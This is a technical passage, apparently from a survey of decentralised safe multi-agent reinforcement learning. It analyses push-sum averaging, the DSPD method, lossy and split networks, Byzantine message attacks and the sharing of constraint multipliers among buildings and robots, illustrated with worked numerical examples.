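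A lost message has the same effect on a two-way link. In the earlier example of three agents on a line, one round of Metropolis weights turned the costs 5, 3 and 6 into 4.33, 4.67 and 5.00. If the middle agent's message to the first is lost, the first agent keeps its 5 while the other two move as before. The total is then 14.67 instead of 14, and later rounds preserve the error.

The theorem in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* still holds with such errors if they cancel out on average over the random links. They don't cancel if one transmitter is always stronger than another. The theorem for Kahe and Kebriaei's distributed primal-dual method is stricter, requiring balanced weights at every step.

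### Push-sum

Push-sum lets the sender do the balancing. Each agent splits its number into equal shares, one for itself and one for each agent that can hear it, and every agent adds up the shares it receives. No share disappears, so the total stays constant even if all links are one-way. But agents that hear many others end up with too much, and agents that hear few end up with too little. To correct for this, every agent also sends around a second number $y$, which starts at 1 and follows the same rule:

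$$x_i\leftarrow\sum_j\frac{x_j}{d_j},\qquad y_i\leftarrow\sum_j\frac{y_j}{d_j},\qquad z_i=\frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

The sums run over agent $i$ and the agents it hears, and $d_j$ is the number of shares agent $j$ makes. In the long run, an agent that collects twice its fair share of $x$ also collects twice its fair share of $y$, so the ratio $z_i$ converges to the true average.

Let A reach B and C, let B reach only C, and let C reach only A. A splits its cost of 3 into three shares of 1, B splits its 5 into two shares of 2.5, and C splits its 6 into two shares of 3. After one round, A holds $1+3=4$, B holds $1+2.5=3.5$, and C holds $1+2.5+3=6.5$. Their values of $y$ are 0.83, 0.83 and 1.33. The ratios develop as follows:

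| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.20 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 4.85 | 4.44 | 4.65 |
| 3 | 4.72 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 4.68 | 4.66 |

The true average is 4.67. Without the correction, B's own number would settle at 3.11 and C's at 6.22. If each agent instead gave equal weight to every value it receives, all three would settle at 4.44, an underestimate like the one on the line of three.

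Push-sum requires each sender to know how many agents hear it, which is hard to meet with a radio that broadcasts to whoever is in range and gets no reply. If A does not know that C can hear it, A makes two shares of 1.5, but three agents each count one share. The team then agrees on 4.46, which is again too low.

Nedić and Olshevsky (2013), in *Distributed optimization over time-varying directed graphs*, combined push-sum with gradient steps. Their agents converge to a common optimum if every agent's loss is convex, without knowing the network or the size of the team. The error falls as $\ln t/\sqrt t$, and *Subgradient-Push Is of the Optimal Convergence Rate* (2022) improves this to $1/\sqrt t$, the rate of a single learner with all the data. Neither result applies directly to reinforcement learning, because the return of a policy is generally not convex in its parameters. The averaging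 part does carry over. Nedić and Olshevsky prove that the agents' ratios still approach each other while every agent keeps changing its number, as long as the changes shrink to zero. Agents can therefore use push-sum to track a changing multiplier.

### How late a multiplier can arrive

A changing network is usually required to be uniformly strongly connected, meaning that for some window length $B$, the links that appear during each successive window of $B$ steps together let every agent reach every other. The network doesn't have to connect all agents at every step. This condition covers networks whose links alternate between even and odd steps, a case the 2018 theorem leaves out.

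The condition guarantees that information eventually reaches every agent. In each window, at least one agent that lacks the information receives it from one that has it, so with $n$ agents it can take up to $(n-1)B$ steps to reach them all.

The order in which links switch on can greatly change how long a message takes to arrive, even when the links and the window stay the same. Suppose 25 agents form a one-way ring, with one link working at each step and each link working once in every 25-step window. If the links switch on in the direction of travel, a message from the first agent reaches the last in 24 steps. If they switch on in the opposite order, the message waits almost a full window at each agent and takes 577 steps.

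Suppose the last agent's actions push the first agent over its limit. If the first agent's multiplier rises by 0.2 per step, as in the first section's example, it rises by about 5 in the fast case and about 115 in the slow case before the last agent receives any information about this, and the last agent keeps causing the violation in the meantime. Once the last agent reacts, the first agent's multiplier takes time to come back down, and the last agent keeps receiving old values while it does.

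Averaging takes longer than passing on a single message. The bound of Nedić and Olshevsky contains a network-dependent factor that can be as large as $n^{2nB}$, which is about $10^{140}$ for $n = 25$ agents and a window of only $B = 2$ steps. The factor falls to about $4n^3B$, or 125,000, if all agents have the same number of incoming and outgoing links at any given moment. Averaging on real networks is probably far faster than the first figure implies, but a designer who knows only $B$ has no better guarantee.

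### DSPD and its two networks

DSPD, which Dai and colleagues posted in November 2025 and later revised, applies push-sum to safe reinforcement learning. Agents share states, actions, rewards and safety scores over a fixed network that also describes which agents influence each other. They share policy parameters and multipliers over a second network, whose links may be one-way and may change, provided the network is uniformly strongly connected.

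Each agent $i$ must keep its own safety score $G_i$, an expected discounted sum, at or above a threshold $c_i$. Its policy takes as inputs the states and policy parameters of all agents within $\kappa_p$ hops, so the agent needs to know other agents' parameters, which change constantly. For every teammate $j$, it keeps an estimate $\hat\mu_{ij}$ of $j$'s multiplier and a similar estimate of $j$'s policy parameters.

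Let $m_{ij}$ be the amount that agent $i$ holds for $j$'s multiplier and $p_i$ its push-sum correction, which starts at 1. The weight $w_{il}$ is one divided by the number of shares agent $l$ makes, or zero if $i$ cannot hear $l$. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The agents mix what they hold and form their estimates: $p_i\leftarrow\sum_l w_{il}p_l$ and $\hat\mu_{ij}=\frac1{p_i}\sum_l w_{il}m_{lj}$.
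2. They run the team's policies, and each agent updates its own multiplier from its measured score $\hat G_i$, with $N$ agents and a cap $\Lambda$: $\mu_i\leftarrow\big[\mu_i+\eta_\mu\,(c_i-\hat G_i)/N\big]_0^{\Lambda}$.
3. They add the change to what they hold: $m_{ij}\leftarrow\sum_l w_{il}m_{lj}+w_{ij}N\,(\mu_j^{\text{new}}-\mu_j)$.
4. They run the policies again, and each agent changes its policy parameters along an estimated gradient that uses its estimates of the others' multipliers. The change spreads in the same way as in step 3.

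The factor $N$ in the third step keeps the average of the amounts held for a multiplier equal to its true value. If A's multiplier rises by 0.2 in a team of three, A has to add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the total. With the links of the push-sum example, A, B and C each receive 0.2 immediately.

The runs have random lengths, averaging about 18 steps for the score when $\gamma=0.9$, and the agents weight later steps to make the estimate unbiased. This avoids the bias that short runs caused in the test of Safe Dec-PG.

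### Truncation with coupled policies

For its gradient, an agent uses the rewards and scores of agents within $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ hops, and states and actions within $2\kappa_p$ hops. If rewards and scores are at most $R$ per step and $b$ bounds the gradient of the log-policies, the truncation error is at most

$$\frac{2(1+\Lambda)R\,bN}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\gamma^{\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil},$$

where the exponent is rounded up. The division by $\kappa_p$ reflects that influence can now jump $\kappa_p$ links per step, because agents react to what they see that far away. The bound of Ying and colleagues left out this route, which is why it failed for the convoy of lorries.

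One lemma in the proof is off by one step. With $\kappa=\kappa_p=1$, it assumes that a disturbance two links away does not affect an agent until the second step. But the disturbance can change a neighbour's state after one step, and the agent can react to that state immediately. The theorem still holds, because the neighbourhood of $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ hops is wider than the argument requires.

The bound is loose in practice. With the settings of the wireless test below, it is about $200{,}000\,b$, more than four times the largest value the gradient could take.

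### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Dai and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge to the true values, with an error after $m$ iterations of order $1/m$ for multipliers and $1/\sqrt m$ for policy parameters. The errors shrink at these rates because the agents' step sizes do, which leaves less and less new information to spread. The constants multiplying these rates depend on the network in the same way as the bound of Nedić and Olshevsky, so a long window can make the early errors very large.

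The main theorem shows that, with high probability, there is an iteration at which small changes to the policies could hardly raise the Lagrangian further, apart from the truncation error. It does not identify that iteration. Making the squared measure of this remaining room for improvement ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations, and more runs in each.

The theorem for DSPD also does not establish whether the limits hold. Dai and colleagues note that a stationary point of the Lagrangian need not be feasible, and they leave a rate for the constraint violation to future work. Lu and colleagues proved more for Safe Dec-PG on a fixed network, because their measure includes a term, absent from the DSPD theorem, that compares each cost with its limit.

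The proof uses only the fact that the constraint multipliers change slowly, so it would still hold if the agents lowered the multipliers on violated constraints and raised them on satisfied ones. The theorem's step size makes the multipliers change very slowly. With 25 agents, a constant shortfall of 1 in an agent's score raises its multiplier by only about 0.29 in the first million iterations.

Memory is also a limit, because each agent stores estimates for the whole team but uses only those for agents a few hops away. If every policy has 1,000 parameters, each agent in a team of 100 stores about 100,000 numbers and sends them all to its neighbours at every iteration. That is half as much as in Safe Dec-PG, but it grows with team size in the same way. Dai and colleagues prove that each agent's estimates converge to every agent's true parameters, so an intruder who reads one agent's memory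 eventually learns them all. This undermines their claim that the local estimates limit the exposure of private parameters.

The assumption that the network of influence never changes and that messages always arrive in time suits wall-mounted radio transmitters better than vehicles that meet and part. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the topology change as robots move and reports tests on real wheeled robots. But its method trains with a centralised critic and relies for safety on a layer that screens each action, so it does not show how to learn the limits over unreliable links.

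### Twenty-five transmitters

The DSPD experiment has 25 agents in a 5-by-5 grid of blocks, with 16 access points at the inner corners. In each time slot, an agent receives a new packet with probability 0.5, and a packet expires after two slots. An agent can send to an access point at a corner of its block. The packet gets through with probability 0.8 if no other agent uses that point in the same slot, and fails otherwise. Each agent's discounted number of transmissions may not exceed 3.56. An agent that sent in every slot would reach 10, so the limit allows it to send about 36% of the time.

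The agents send parameters and multipliers over a one-way ring whose links alternate between iterations. In one iteration, agent 0 can send to 1, 2 to 3, and so on, with agent 24 sending to 0. In the next, agent 1 can send to 2, 3 to 4, and so on. No doubly stochastic matrix could use any of these links. Information takes about 25 iterations to travel around the ring.

Over 16 random seeds, DSPD achieved a clearly higher return than both the method of Ying and colleagues and MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three methods started over the transmission budget. DSPD was the first to get within it and finished furthest below it. The errors in the agents' estimates fell towards zero. Dai and colleagues give these results as curves, without a table of final values.

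This is decent evidence that push-sum works for the estimates, but weaker evidence about safety. An agent can always meet its transmission budget by staying silent, whatever its neighbours do. If a multiplier reaches the neighbours late, the team may lose some throughput, but the agent that owns the multiplier can still correct the violation. A limit on collisions between vehicles would be a harder test. The published curve also shows the average over all agents, which can be within budget while some agents exceed theirs.

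The experiment hardly tests truncation either. With $\kappa=\kappa_p=1$, each agent receives rewards and scores from agents up to three hops away, which on this grid means 21 of the 25 agents on average. The nine agents in the middle receive them from all 25.

### Links that fail at random

Dai and colleagues leave lossy links to future work. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* allows them. It considers robots that must keep each of several regions occupied for a set fraction of the time, and it bounds the violation of these requirements. Each link works with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the others. The network may be disconnected at every step, as long as the graph of all possible links is connected.

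The robots need very little communication. A robot inside a region records a 1 for that region and time step, and every robot takes the maximum of its own record and its neighbours'. A maximum needs no balanced weights. Hearing the same 1 twice changes nothing, and a lost message only delays it. After every $T_0$ steps, robot $i$ updates its copy of the multipliers, one per region, by

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\big[(1-\alpha)\lambda_i+\eta\,(c-\hat r_i)\big]_+,$$

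where $\hat r_i$ is the share of those steps for which it knows that the region was occupied. The factor $1-\alpha$ makes old errors fade. Without it, every missed message would leave a permanent trace, and the copies could drift apart without limit. With it, the expected error of a copy is at most

$$\frac{\eta\,d_G}{\alpha\,T_0\,p},$$

where $d_G$ is the largest number of links between any two robots. Halving the reliability of the links doubles the bound.

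The fading also weakens the multipliers, which reduces safety somewhat. The theorem guarantees, with probability 1, that the long-run occupation of each region falls short of its target by at most $\sqrt{\alpha M}$. With six regions and $\alpha=0.01$, this bound is 0.24, so a region that needs a robot half the time is guaranteed one only about a quarter of the time. Making the bound ten times smaller requires an $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller, and the theorem then requires $\eta/T_0$ to be about a hundred times smaller too. If targets raised by the size of the bound are still feasible, the robots can aim for those and fully meet the original ones.

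A lost message can make a robot believe that a region is empty when somebody is there, but never the reverse, so its multipliers are never too low and the error is on the safe side. The error would be on the unsafe side if the constraint were a limit on harm. For example, if the robots recorded collisions instead of visits, each lost message would hide a violation.

In simulations, five robots patrolled six regions and met the targets in every run. The method shows how a trained team can keep its limits over unreliable links, but it still depends on joint training beforehand, during which all robots have the same multipliers. How a team could learn to keep its limits over such links is therefore not shown. The theorem also assumes that a robot can stay in a region indefinitely and that a team with one fewer robot could in principle meet all the targets.

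### Lost shares, splits and changing teams

Push-sum has no such protection against lost messages. Suppose C's first message to A disappears in the example above. It contained 3 units of cost and 0.5 of $y$, so the team is left with 11 and 2.5. The agents then agree on $11/2.5=4.4$, which implies a total cost of 13.2 instead of 14, and later rounds do not correct the error. A delayed message does less damage because the missing shares still arrive.

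Each sender can prevent such losses by transmitting the running total of all the shares it has sent over a link. The receiver subtracts the last total it received, so the next message to arrive also delivers whatever was lost. *An Analysis Tool for Push-Sum Based Distributed Optimization* (2023) notes that push-sum methods can be adapted to delays, asynchronous updates and dropped packets. However, the convergence theorem for DSPD covers none of these adaptations.

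If the network splits permanently, no window is long enough to connect all the agents, so none of these theorems applies. Suppose the limit on total cost is 13.5, and A and B lose contact with C before they start averaging. A and B find an average of 4 and, still counting three agents, estimate a total of 12. C, whose own cost is 6, estimates 18. The true total is 14, so A and B lower their multipliers while the team is over its limit. In DSPD, where each limit belongs to one agent, a split is worse for an agent whose safety depends on agents on the other side, because it can raise its multiplier to the cap without any response from them.

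The agents may not notice the split. An agent that doesn't know the length of the window can't tell a split from a window that is longer than it thought. If it knows that the length is at most $B$, it can conclude that something is wrong after $(n-1)B$ steps without any news of a teammate, which is 600 steps in the ring example.

Agents that leave cause a different error. Suppose C breaks down after the second round of push-sum and its $x$ and $y$ are lost. A and B are left with totals of 7.67 for $x$ and 1.64 for $y$, so they agree on 4.68, although their own costs average 4. C can avoid this error if, before leaving, it subtracts its original cost of 6 from its $x$ and its original 1 from its $y$, then sends the remaining 0.33 and 0.36 to A. The totals are then 8 and 2, and the ratio converges to 4. An agent that fails without warning cannot do this, and such agents are often the ones that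 matter for safety. A new agent can join by starting with its own cost and $y=1$.

Changes in team membership cause problems even if the agents still compute a correct average. A critic that evaluates joint actions has the wrong inputs as soon as the team grows or shrinks, and policies that were safe together may be unsafe after an agent leaves. The convergence theorems assume a fixed team. DSPD also uses the number of agents in its update rules, so every agent would have to be told of each arrival and departure.

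### False messages and dishonest agents

Some agents may send wrong values, either on purpose or because of a fault. In distributed computing, a Byzantine agent is one that can deviate from the rules in any way. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) reports that earlier work showed exact learning is generally impossible with such agents in the team. Many methods use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. These methods guarantee convergence only to somewhere near the attack-free result, and the distance from it is hard to determine.

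Lee and Panagou prove exact convergence for a weaker kind of attack. All agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or drop up to $F$ transmissions in the whole network at each time step. The agents communicate in two rounds. In the first, each agent sends its neighbours the parameters of its critic and of its model of the team's reward, and in the second, it forwards everything it has received. An agent gets several copies of the same message by different routes and accepts it only if at least $r-F$ copies are identical.

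A route between two agents is either a direct link or a path through one common neighbour. Agents that exchange parameters need at least $r$ routes between them, with $r>2F$, and these pairs must connect the whole team. Every other pair may have at most $r-2F-1$ routes, so that the attacker can't make one agent accept a message while the other rejects the reply. With four agents that are all linked to each other, every pair has three routes. If the attacker changes one copy of a message, the receiver still gets two true copies, and it accepts a value that appears twice.

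Under these conditions, every value the agents accept is genuine and the averaging weights are doubly stochastic. With linear models, the critics, reward models and policies then converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. The network may change, but it must meet the condition at every step, and sparse networks generally don't. On a ring of 10 agents, no pair has more than one route, so the team cannot tolerate even one altered message.

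The filter should work as well for costs and multipliers as for reward, because an agent that accepts only genuine messages can average any quantity they contain. A method such as Kahe and Kebriaei's, which needs balanced weights on a changing two-way network, could therefore run on top of the filter. But Lee and Panagou's proof covers only reward, and their result doesn't remove the weaknesses of the underlying constrained method, such as capped multipliers.

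Redundant routes can't expose an agent that lies about its own cost, because every route carries the same false value. If C reports 1 when its cost is 6, the team computes a total of 9 and concludes that it is within a limit of 10, while the true total is 14. In DSPD, an agent can also lie in the other direction by reporting a multiplier at the cap, which can make its neighbours sacrifice reward for a limit that is not at risk of being exceeded.

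Trimming does not help with C's lie. The reported costs are 3, 5 and 1, and discarding the highest and lowest leaves 3, which again gives an estimated total of 9. Trimming can even make an honest team less safe. If C's cost rises to 30 and C reports it truthfully, the trimmed mean is 5 and the estimated total is 15, when the true total is 38. Discarding extreme values is often a reasonable precaution for rewards, but an extreme safety cost may come from the one agent that is in trouble.

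## Sharing one limit among all agents

Many safety limits apply to a total, such as the load on a power line or the emissions of a fleet. These limits do not set each agent's share, so even an honest team with reliable links has to work out how to divide the total.

### Why equal shares waste capacity

The simplest approach is to divide the limit equally, which requires no messages between agents. If the limit is $c$ and there are $N$ agents, each keeps its own cost below $c/N$, so the total cannot exceed $c$. But equal shares can leave capacity unused when agents have different needs. Suppose three buildings share a power line with a capacity of 12 units, and one needs 7 units while the others need 2 each. The line could supply all 11 units, but with equal shares of 4, the first building is 3 units short while 4 units go unused.

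Equal shares can also cause more discomfort than necessary when everyone has to cut back. Suppose two buildings must reduce their joint use by 5 units. A cut of $x$ units causes discomfort of $x^2$ in the first building and only $x^2/4$ in the second, which has better insulation. Two cuts of 2.5 cause a total discomfort of 7.8, whereas cuts of 1 and 4 cause 5, the lowest possible total. Charging both buildings a common price of 2 per unit used leads to these cuts, because the first building then gains by cutting up to 1 unit and the second by cutting up to 4. Neither needs to know how well the other is insulated. This price is the Lagrange multiplier for the shared limit.

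Agents cannot find this shared multiplier without communication. A building that uses 4 units can't tell whether the total is 8 or 16. It can only compare its use with $c/N$ and raise its own multiplier until its use falls to that level, which again divides the limit into equal shares.

### Learning a policy for every price

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson solve this problem in two stages in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*. Each agent first learns, on its own, how to act for every possible weight on the shared limit (the Lagrange multiplier). Then, while acting, the agents agree on a weight by averaging with their neighbours.

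*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) introduced state augmentation, which makes the multiplier an input to the policy, for a single agent. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. An agent that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

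Fixed multipliers cannot lead a learner to this policy. Let a step at the base earn 1 and a step at either site earn $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent does best by alternating between the base and a site, and it may choose the same site every time. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it does best by staying at one site forever. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns 1 per step, so the learner has no reason to pick the right one. Using different multipliers for the sites is worse, because the agent then ignores the site with the lower one. There is no duality gap here, so the multiplier gives the correct value, but it does not single out a policy that attains it.

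The remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts, as the agents that cover several areas do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent's long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1. With one constraint, the agent's average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size and $B$ is the largest difference between a single step's score and its target. The proof requires some slack in the constraints, unbiased estimates of how the current policy performs, and a policy that is optimal for every multiplier.

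The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time, not any single policy. If an engineer stopped the updates and froze the multipliers, the agent might never leave the first site. FedNPG has a similar weakness because it draws one policy from the run and keeps it. With state augmentation, the switching happens within a single run, so each run satisfies the limits in the long term.

### Averaging the price while acting

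The multi-agent version needs three assumptions. Each agent acts on its own state alone, no agent's action affects another agent's state, and the team's reward and cost are sums of individual rewards and costs. Write $J_i$ and $C_i$ for agent $i$'s long-run average reward and cost per step. The Lagrangian then splits into one term per agent:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[J_i(\pi_i)+\lambda\Big(\frac cN-C_i(\pi_i)\Big)\Big].$$

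For a fixed multiplier, each agent's term in the Lagrangian depends only on its own policy. Each agent can therefore train in a simulator without other agents, with a new random multiplier in each episode, and agents of the same type can share one policy. Because the problem separates across agents, independent policies leave no duality gap.

During operation, each agent repeats three steps:

1. It compares its latest cost with the equal share and updates its own copy of the multiplier: $\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\alpha(c_i-c/N)\big)$.
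2. It sends $\lambda_i$ to its neighbours and moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the average of theirs. The agents may repeat this step several times.
3. It chooses its next action from its own state and $\lambda_i$.

The equal share in the first step no longer limits any individual agent. If one building uses 3 units more than its share and two others each use 1.5 units less, the three updates cancel out once the agents average them. Each message is a single number, compared with about 10,000 numbers for five agents in Safe Dec-PG.

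This simple approach applies only to a narrow range of problems. Heating systems in separate buildings satisfy its assumptions, but three robots pushing one package do not, and neither do vehicles that slow each other down. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) studies a closely related structure, in which each agent has its own decision process and only limits on summed costs connect the agents. Its budget applies to every joint action, not just to an average. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) imposes an equally strict budget, but assumes identical agents and a known model.

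### How far the team can exceed the limit

Agents on a sparse network never agree exactly, because each new cost pushes their multipliers apart again. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the effect on the total cost. If the average multiplier converges to the correct value, then in the long run

$$\sum_i C_i\ \le\ c+L_V\sqrt N\;\frac{\rho^R}{1-\rho^R}\;\alpha\sigma+N\delta.$$

Here $L_V$ is the most that one agent's average cost can change per unit change in the multiplier, and $\sigma$ is the length of the vector of differences between the agents' costs and their average. The spectral gap is $1-\rho$, $R$ is the number of rounds per step, and $\delta$ is the error from imperfect training.

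The experiments used $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$ and one round per step. With these settings, the middle term comes to:

| Network | Agents | $\rho$ | Bound on the excess, in multiples of $L_V\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to each other | 10 | 0.98889 | 2.8 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.99809 | 16.5 |
| All linked to each other | 100 | 0.98990 | 9.8 |
| Ring | 100 | 0.99998 | about 5,070 |

The sparse network's bound is about six times as large as the dense one's for 10 agents, and more than 500 times as large for 100 agents. Much of this is avoidable, because with $\varepsilon=0.01$ an agent gives its neighbours' values a total weight of only 1%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 lowers the bound from about 5,070 to about 101 on the ring of 100, and from 16.5 to 0.3 on the ring of 10, without extra messages.

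The bound also requires each agent's cost to change smoothly with the multiplier. But in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy changes in jumps. In the first section's example, the cost falls from 4 to 0 as the multiplier passes 0.6. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that a neural network that takes the multiplier as an input can smooth this jump. However, a smooth cost curve must differ from the best policy's cost by at least 2 somewhere near the jump, so this part of the violation is included in $\delta$, and more averaging cannot reduce it.

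### Agents with more links count for more

On networks where some agents have more links than others, the average multiplier generally does not converge to the correct value. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues derive that averaging with neighbours gives each agent influence in proportion to its number of links. The agents' costs have the same weights in the team's average, so the multipliers stop changing when the weighted average of the costs equals $c/N$. The total cost may then be far from $c$.

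A star-shaped network shows how large the error can be. (The following calculation is not in the paper.) Let one hub have links to four leaves, and let the limit be 5, so the equal share is 1. The hub has four links and each leaf has one, so the hub's weight is 4/8 and each leaf's is 1/8. If the hub uses nothing and each leaf uses 2, the weighted average is

$$\tfrac12\times0+4\times\tfrac18\times2=1,$$

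which is exactly the equal share. The average multiplier stops moving, although the team uses 8 units with a limit of 5.

Suppose that each leaf responds to its multiplier by using $4-\lambda$ units and that the hub never uses any. The correct multiplier is 2.75, at which each leaf uses 1.25 units and the total is 5. The algorithm instead settles with the leaves at a multiplier of 2, so the total is 8, and the leaves cannot detect the error from their messages. If the hub uses 2 units and the leaves use none, the multipliers also settle, but 3 units of capacity go unused. In general, the total can reach the limit times the average number of links per agent, divided by the smallest number of links any agent has. On a large star, that is almost twice the limit.

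The violation bound does not cover this case because it assumes, among other things, that the weighted average of the multipliers approaches the value a central learner would find. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues justify this assumption by citing step sizes that shrink over time. Smaller steps bring the agents' multipliers closer together, but on the star the agents would then agree on 2 rather than 2.75.

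Doubly stochastic weights fix the method, as they do for Kahe and Kebriaei's. With Metropolis weights, the hub and each leaf give each other's multiplier a weight of 1/5, and unless some multiplier is at zero, the average multiplier can stop changing only when the total is 5. Alternatively, the agents can keep the original averaging and each divide their own multiplier step by their number of links, which cancels the extra influence. The problem does not arise on a ring or a fully connected network, because every agent has the same number of links.

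### Seven buildings on one grid

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method on simulated buildings with solar panels and batteries, using data from CityLearn, a research environment for building energy. At each step, a building decides how much electricity to take from the grid and from its battery, and it can postpone some of its demand. The buildings jointly minimise the electricity bill while keeping average grid use below a limit. Each building also has a private multiplier that penalises unmet demand, so the building cannot meet the limit by postponing demand forever.

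The main test had seven buildings in two weakly connected groups. One building in each group needed twice as much electricity as the others. The limit was 27% of peak demand, or 47.1 kWh per step. Grid use stayed below the limit with and without consensus. With consensus, the multipliers converged and the backlog of postponed demand stayed stable. Without it, grid use stayed below the limit only because the backlog kept growing, and the multipliers of the two large buildings rose to the cap of 15. With a limit of 20% of peak demand, the buildings failed even when they communicated. Without communication, they also failed at 30% and 40%.

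Equal shares explain this pattern. When the buildings met all their demand, they used 44.9 kWh on average, or 25.7% of peak demand, so they could stay within a 27% limit but not a 20% one. If grid use is roughly proportional to demand, a large building needs about 10 kWh and a small one about 5. An equal share of the 27% limit is 6.7 kWh, which is more than a small building needs but too little for a large one. The share rises to 7.5 kWh at 30% and to almost exactly 10 kWh at 40%, which is about what a large building needs.

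Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that consensus is necessary for feasibility. This is true compared with equal shares, but they did not test fixed shares proportional to demand. Those would have given a large building 10.5 kWh and a small one 5.2 kWh, probably enough for both without any messages. However, someone must know every building's demand in advance and revise the shares when it changes. Consensus avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it even where it isn't necessary.

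They also trained 414 sets of policies with fixed multipliers, one for each combination of a penalty on grid use and a penalty on unmet demand. Only seven combinations kept grid use below the limit and the backlog stable, which is good evidence that guessing the multipliers is unlikely to work. They then used one of the seven pairs in four standard multi-agent methods, two of which exceeded the grid limit. The comparison is uneven because those methods had to keep their multipliers fixed, while the new method could adjust its own.

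To measure the effect of decentralisation, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues replaced the local multipliers with a single one that followed the true total. Over 10 pairs of runs, the decentralised buildings paid 0.09% more on average, and both versions stayed within the limit in every run. Grid use differed by about 0.001 kWh. The multipliers differed much more, at 1.49 for the decentralised version and 2.11 for the central one.

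Amaya-Corredor and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies are robust to differences in the multiplier. The multiplier may instead have little influence on average grid use in this problem. Buildings that meet all their demand must draw whatever their solar panels don't supply, at any price, so the multiplier mostly affects when they draw it. The total also stayed 2.25 kWh below the limit on average. An error like the one on the star could therefore lower the multiplier without showing up in the results. A test in which agents had to give something up to meet the limit would show whether a multiplier that is 30% too low matters.

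The theoretical bound is too loose to be of much use for these seven buildings. The steepest response that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues measured was 8.44 kWh per unit of multiplier. If grid use is again proportional to demand, the bound allows an excess of about 110 kWh on a fully connected network and 350 kWh on a ring. The buildings' combined peak demand is only about 175 kWh.

The method's clearest advantage is scale. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues ran it with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings. The multipliers approached a common value at every size. All the runs used the same two policies, one per type of building, which took 27 minutes to train on a single computer. DSPD's test had 25 agents, and most tests of other constrained methods had fewer. But the comparison with the central version covers only seven buildings,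 and all these results concern average use. A line could still overload on a cold evening while average use stays within the limit.

### Limits on coverage and on collisions

Some shared requirements are not sums of what each agent contributes. For the patrolling robots in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two robots in the same region count the same as one, so the robots cannot train separately. If identical robots with identical multipliers each trained alone, they would all go to the region with the highest multiplier. Buildings that respond to a price in the same way do not cause this problem, because every unit they save counts toward the total.

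The robots therefore start with copies of one policy and then retrain one at a time while the others keep theirs. In the test, the targets ranged from 10% to 60% of the time. One robot learned to divide its time between the two regions with the lowest targets, which were in neighbouring rooms.

The error on the star doesn't affect these robots, because they combine their records by taking the maximum, which gives no extra weight to a robot with more links. But they still have to receive each other's records in time. The robots could communicate whenever they could see each other, and through walls only within a set distance. The team missed some of its targets when that distance was short, but met them all when it was above four metres.

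Total collisions are a sum over pairs of agents, not over individual agents. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) learns two value functions for every pair, one for reward and one for collisions, and combines them using a multiplier. Before each move, the agents choose a joint action by exchanging messages about how good each of their possible actions would be for the pairs they belong to. With three agents, the method achieved 70–82% coverage of the target locations at safety levels of 93–99%, and it also worked with teams of up to 10.

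Training still requires a coordinator to calculate rewards from all agents' positions and to average the whole team's multipliers. A version in which neighbours average the multipliers is future work. In the tests, the experimenters set the multiplier by hand to trace the trade-off between coverage and safety, so the team did not have to find the multiplier for a given limit.

The theory has problems too. It uses a result for single agents to rule out a duality gap for agents that choose independently, but the two robots lifting a beam satisfy all the stated conditions and still have a gap. The theorem also requires some slack in the constraint. The training runs allowed no collisions, so there was no slack and the multiplier could only rise.

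*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) also relies on central training. It studies a mobile network with energy budgets for base stations and limits on how often users switch between stations. It compares multipliers that stay fixed during an episode with penalty weights that change in every time slot, following a running total of how far the limits have been exceeded. These weights work much like multipliers that agents update while they act.

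### Adjusting the shares

Agents can also coordinate by changing their shares. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) studies battery-powered devices that can process data themselves, wait, or send the data to a shared server. Each device $i$ has a limit $\theta_i$ on how often it may use the server. While the limits stay fixed, each device learns alone with its own multiplier, assuming the others use their full limits. The devices revise their limits together only occasionally.

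A device's multiplier measures how much it would gain from a slightly higher limit. The revision weighs this gain against the extra congestion for everyone else. Each device can estimate its part of this calculation by evaluating its own policy at three settings, however large the team is. If the devices were dividing a fixed budget, they could move capacity from those with low multipliers to those with high ones until all multipliers were equal, which would give the common price again.

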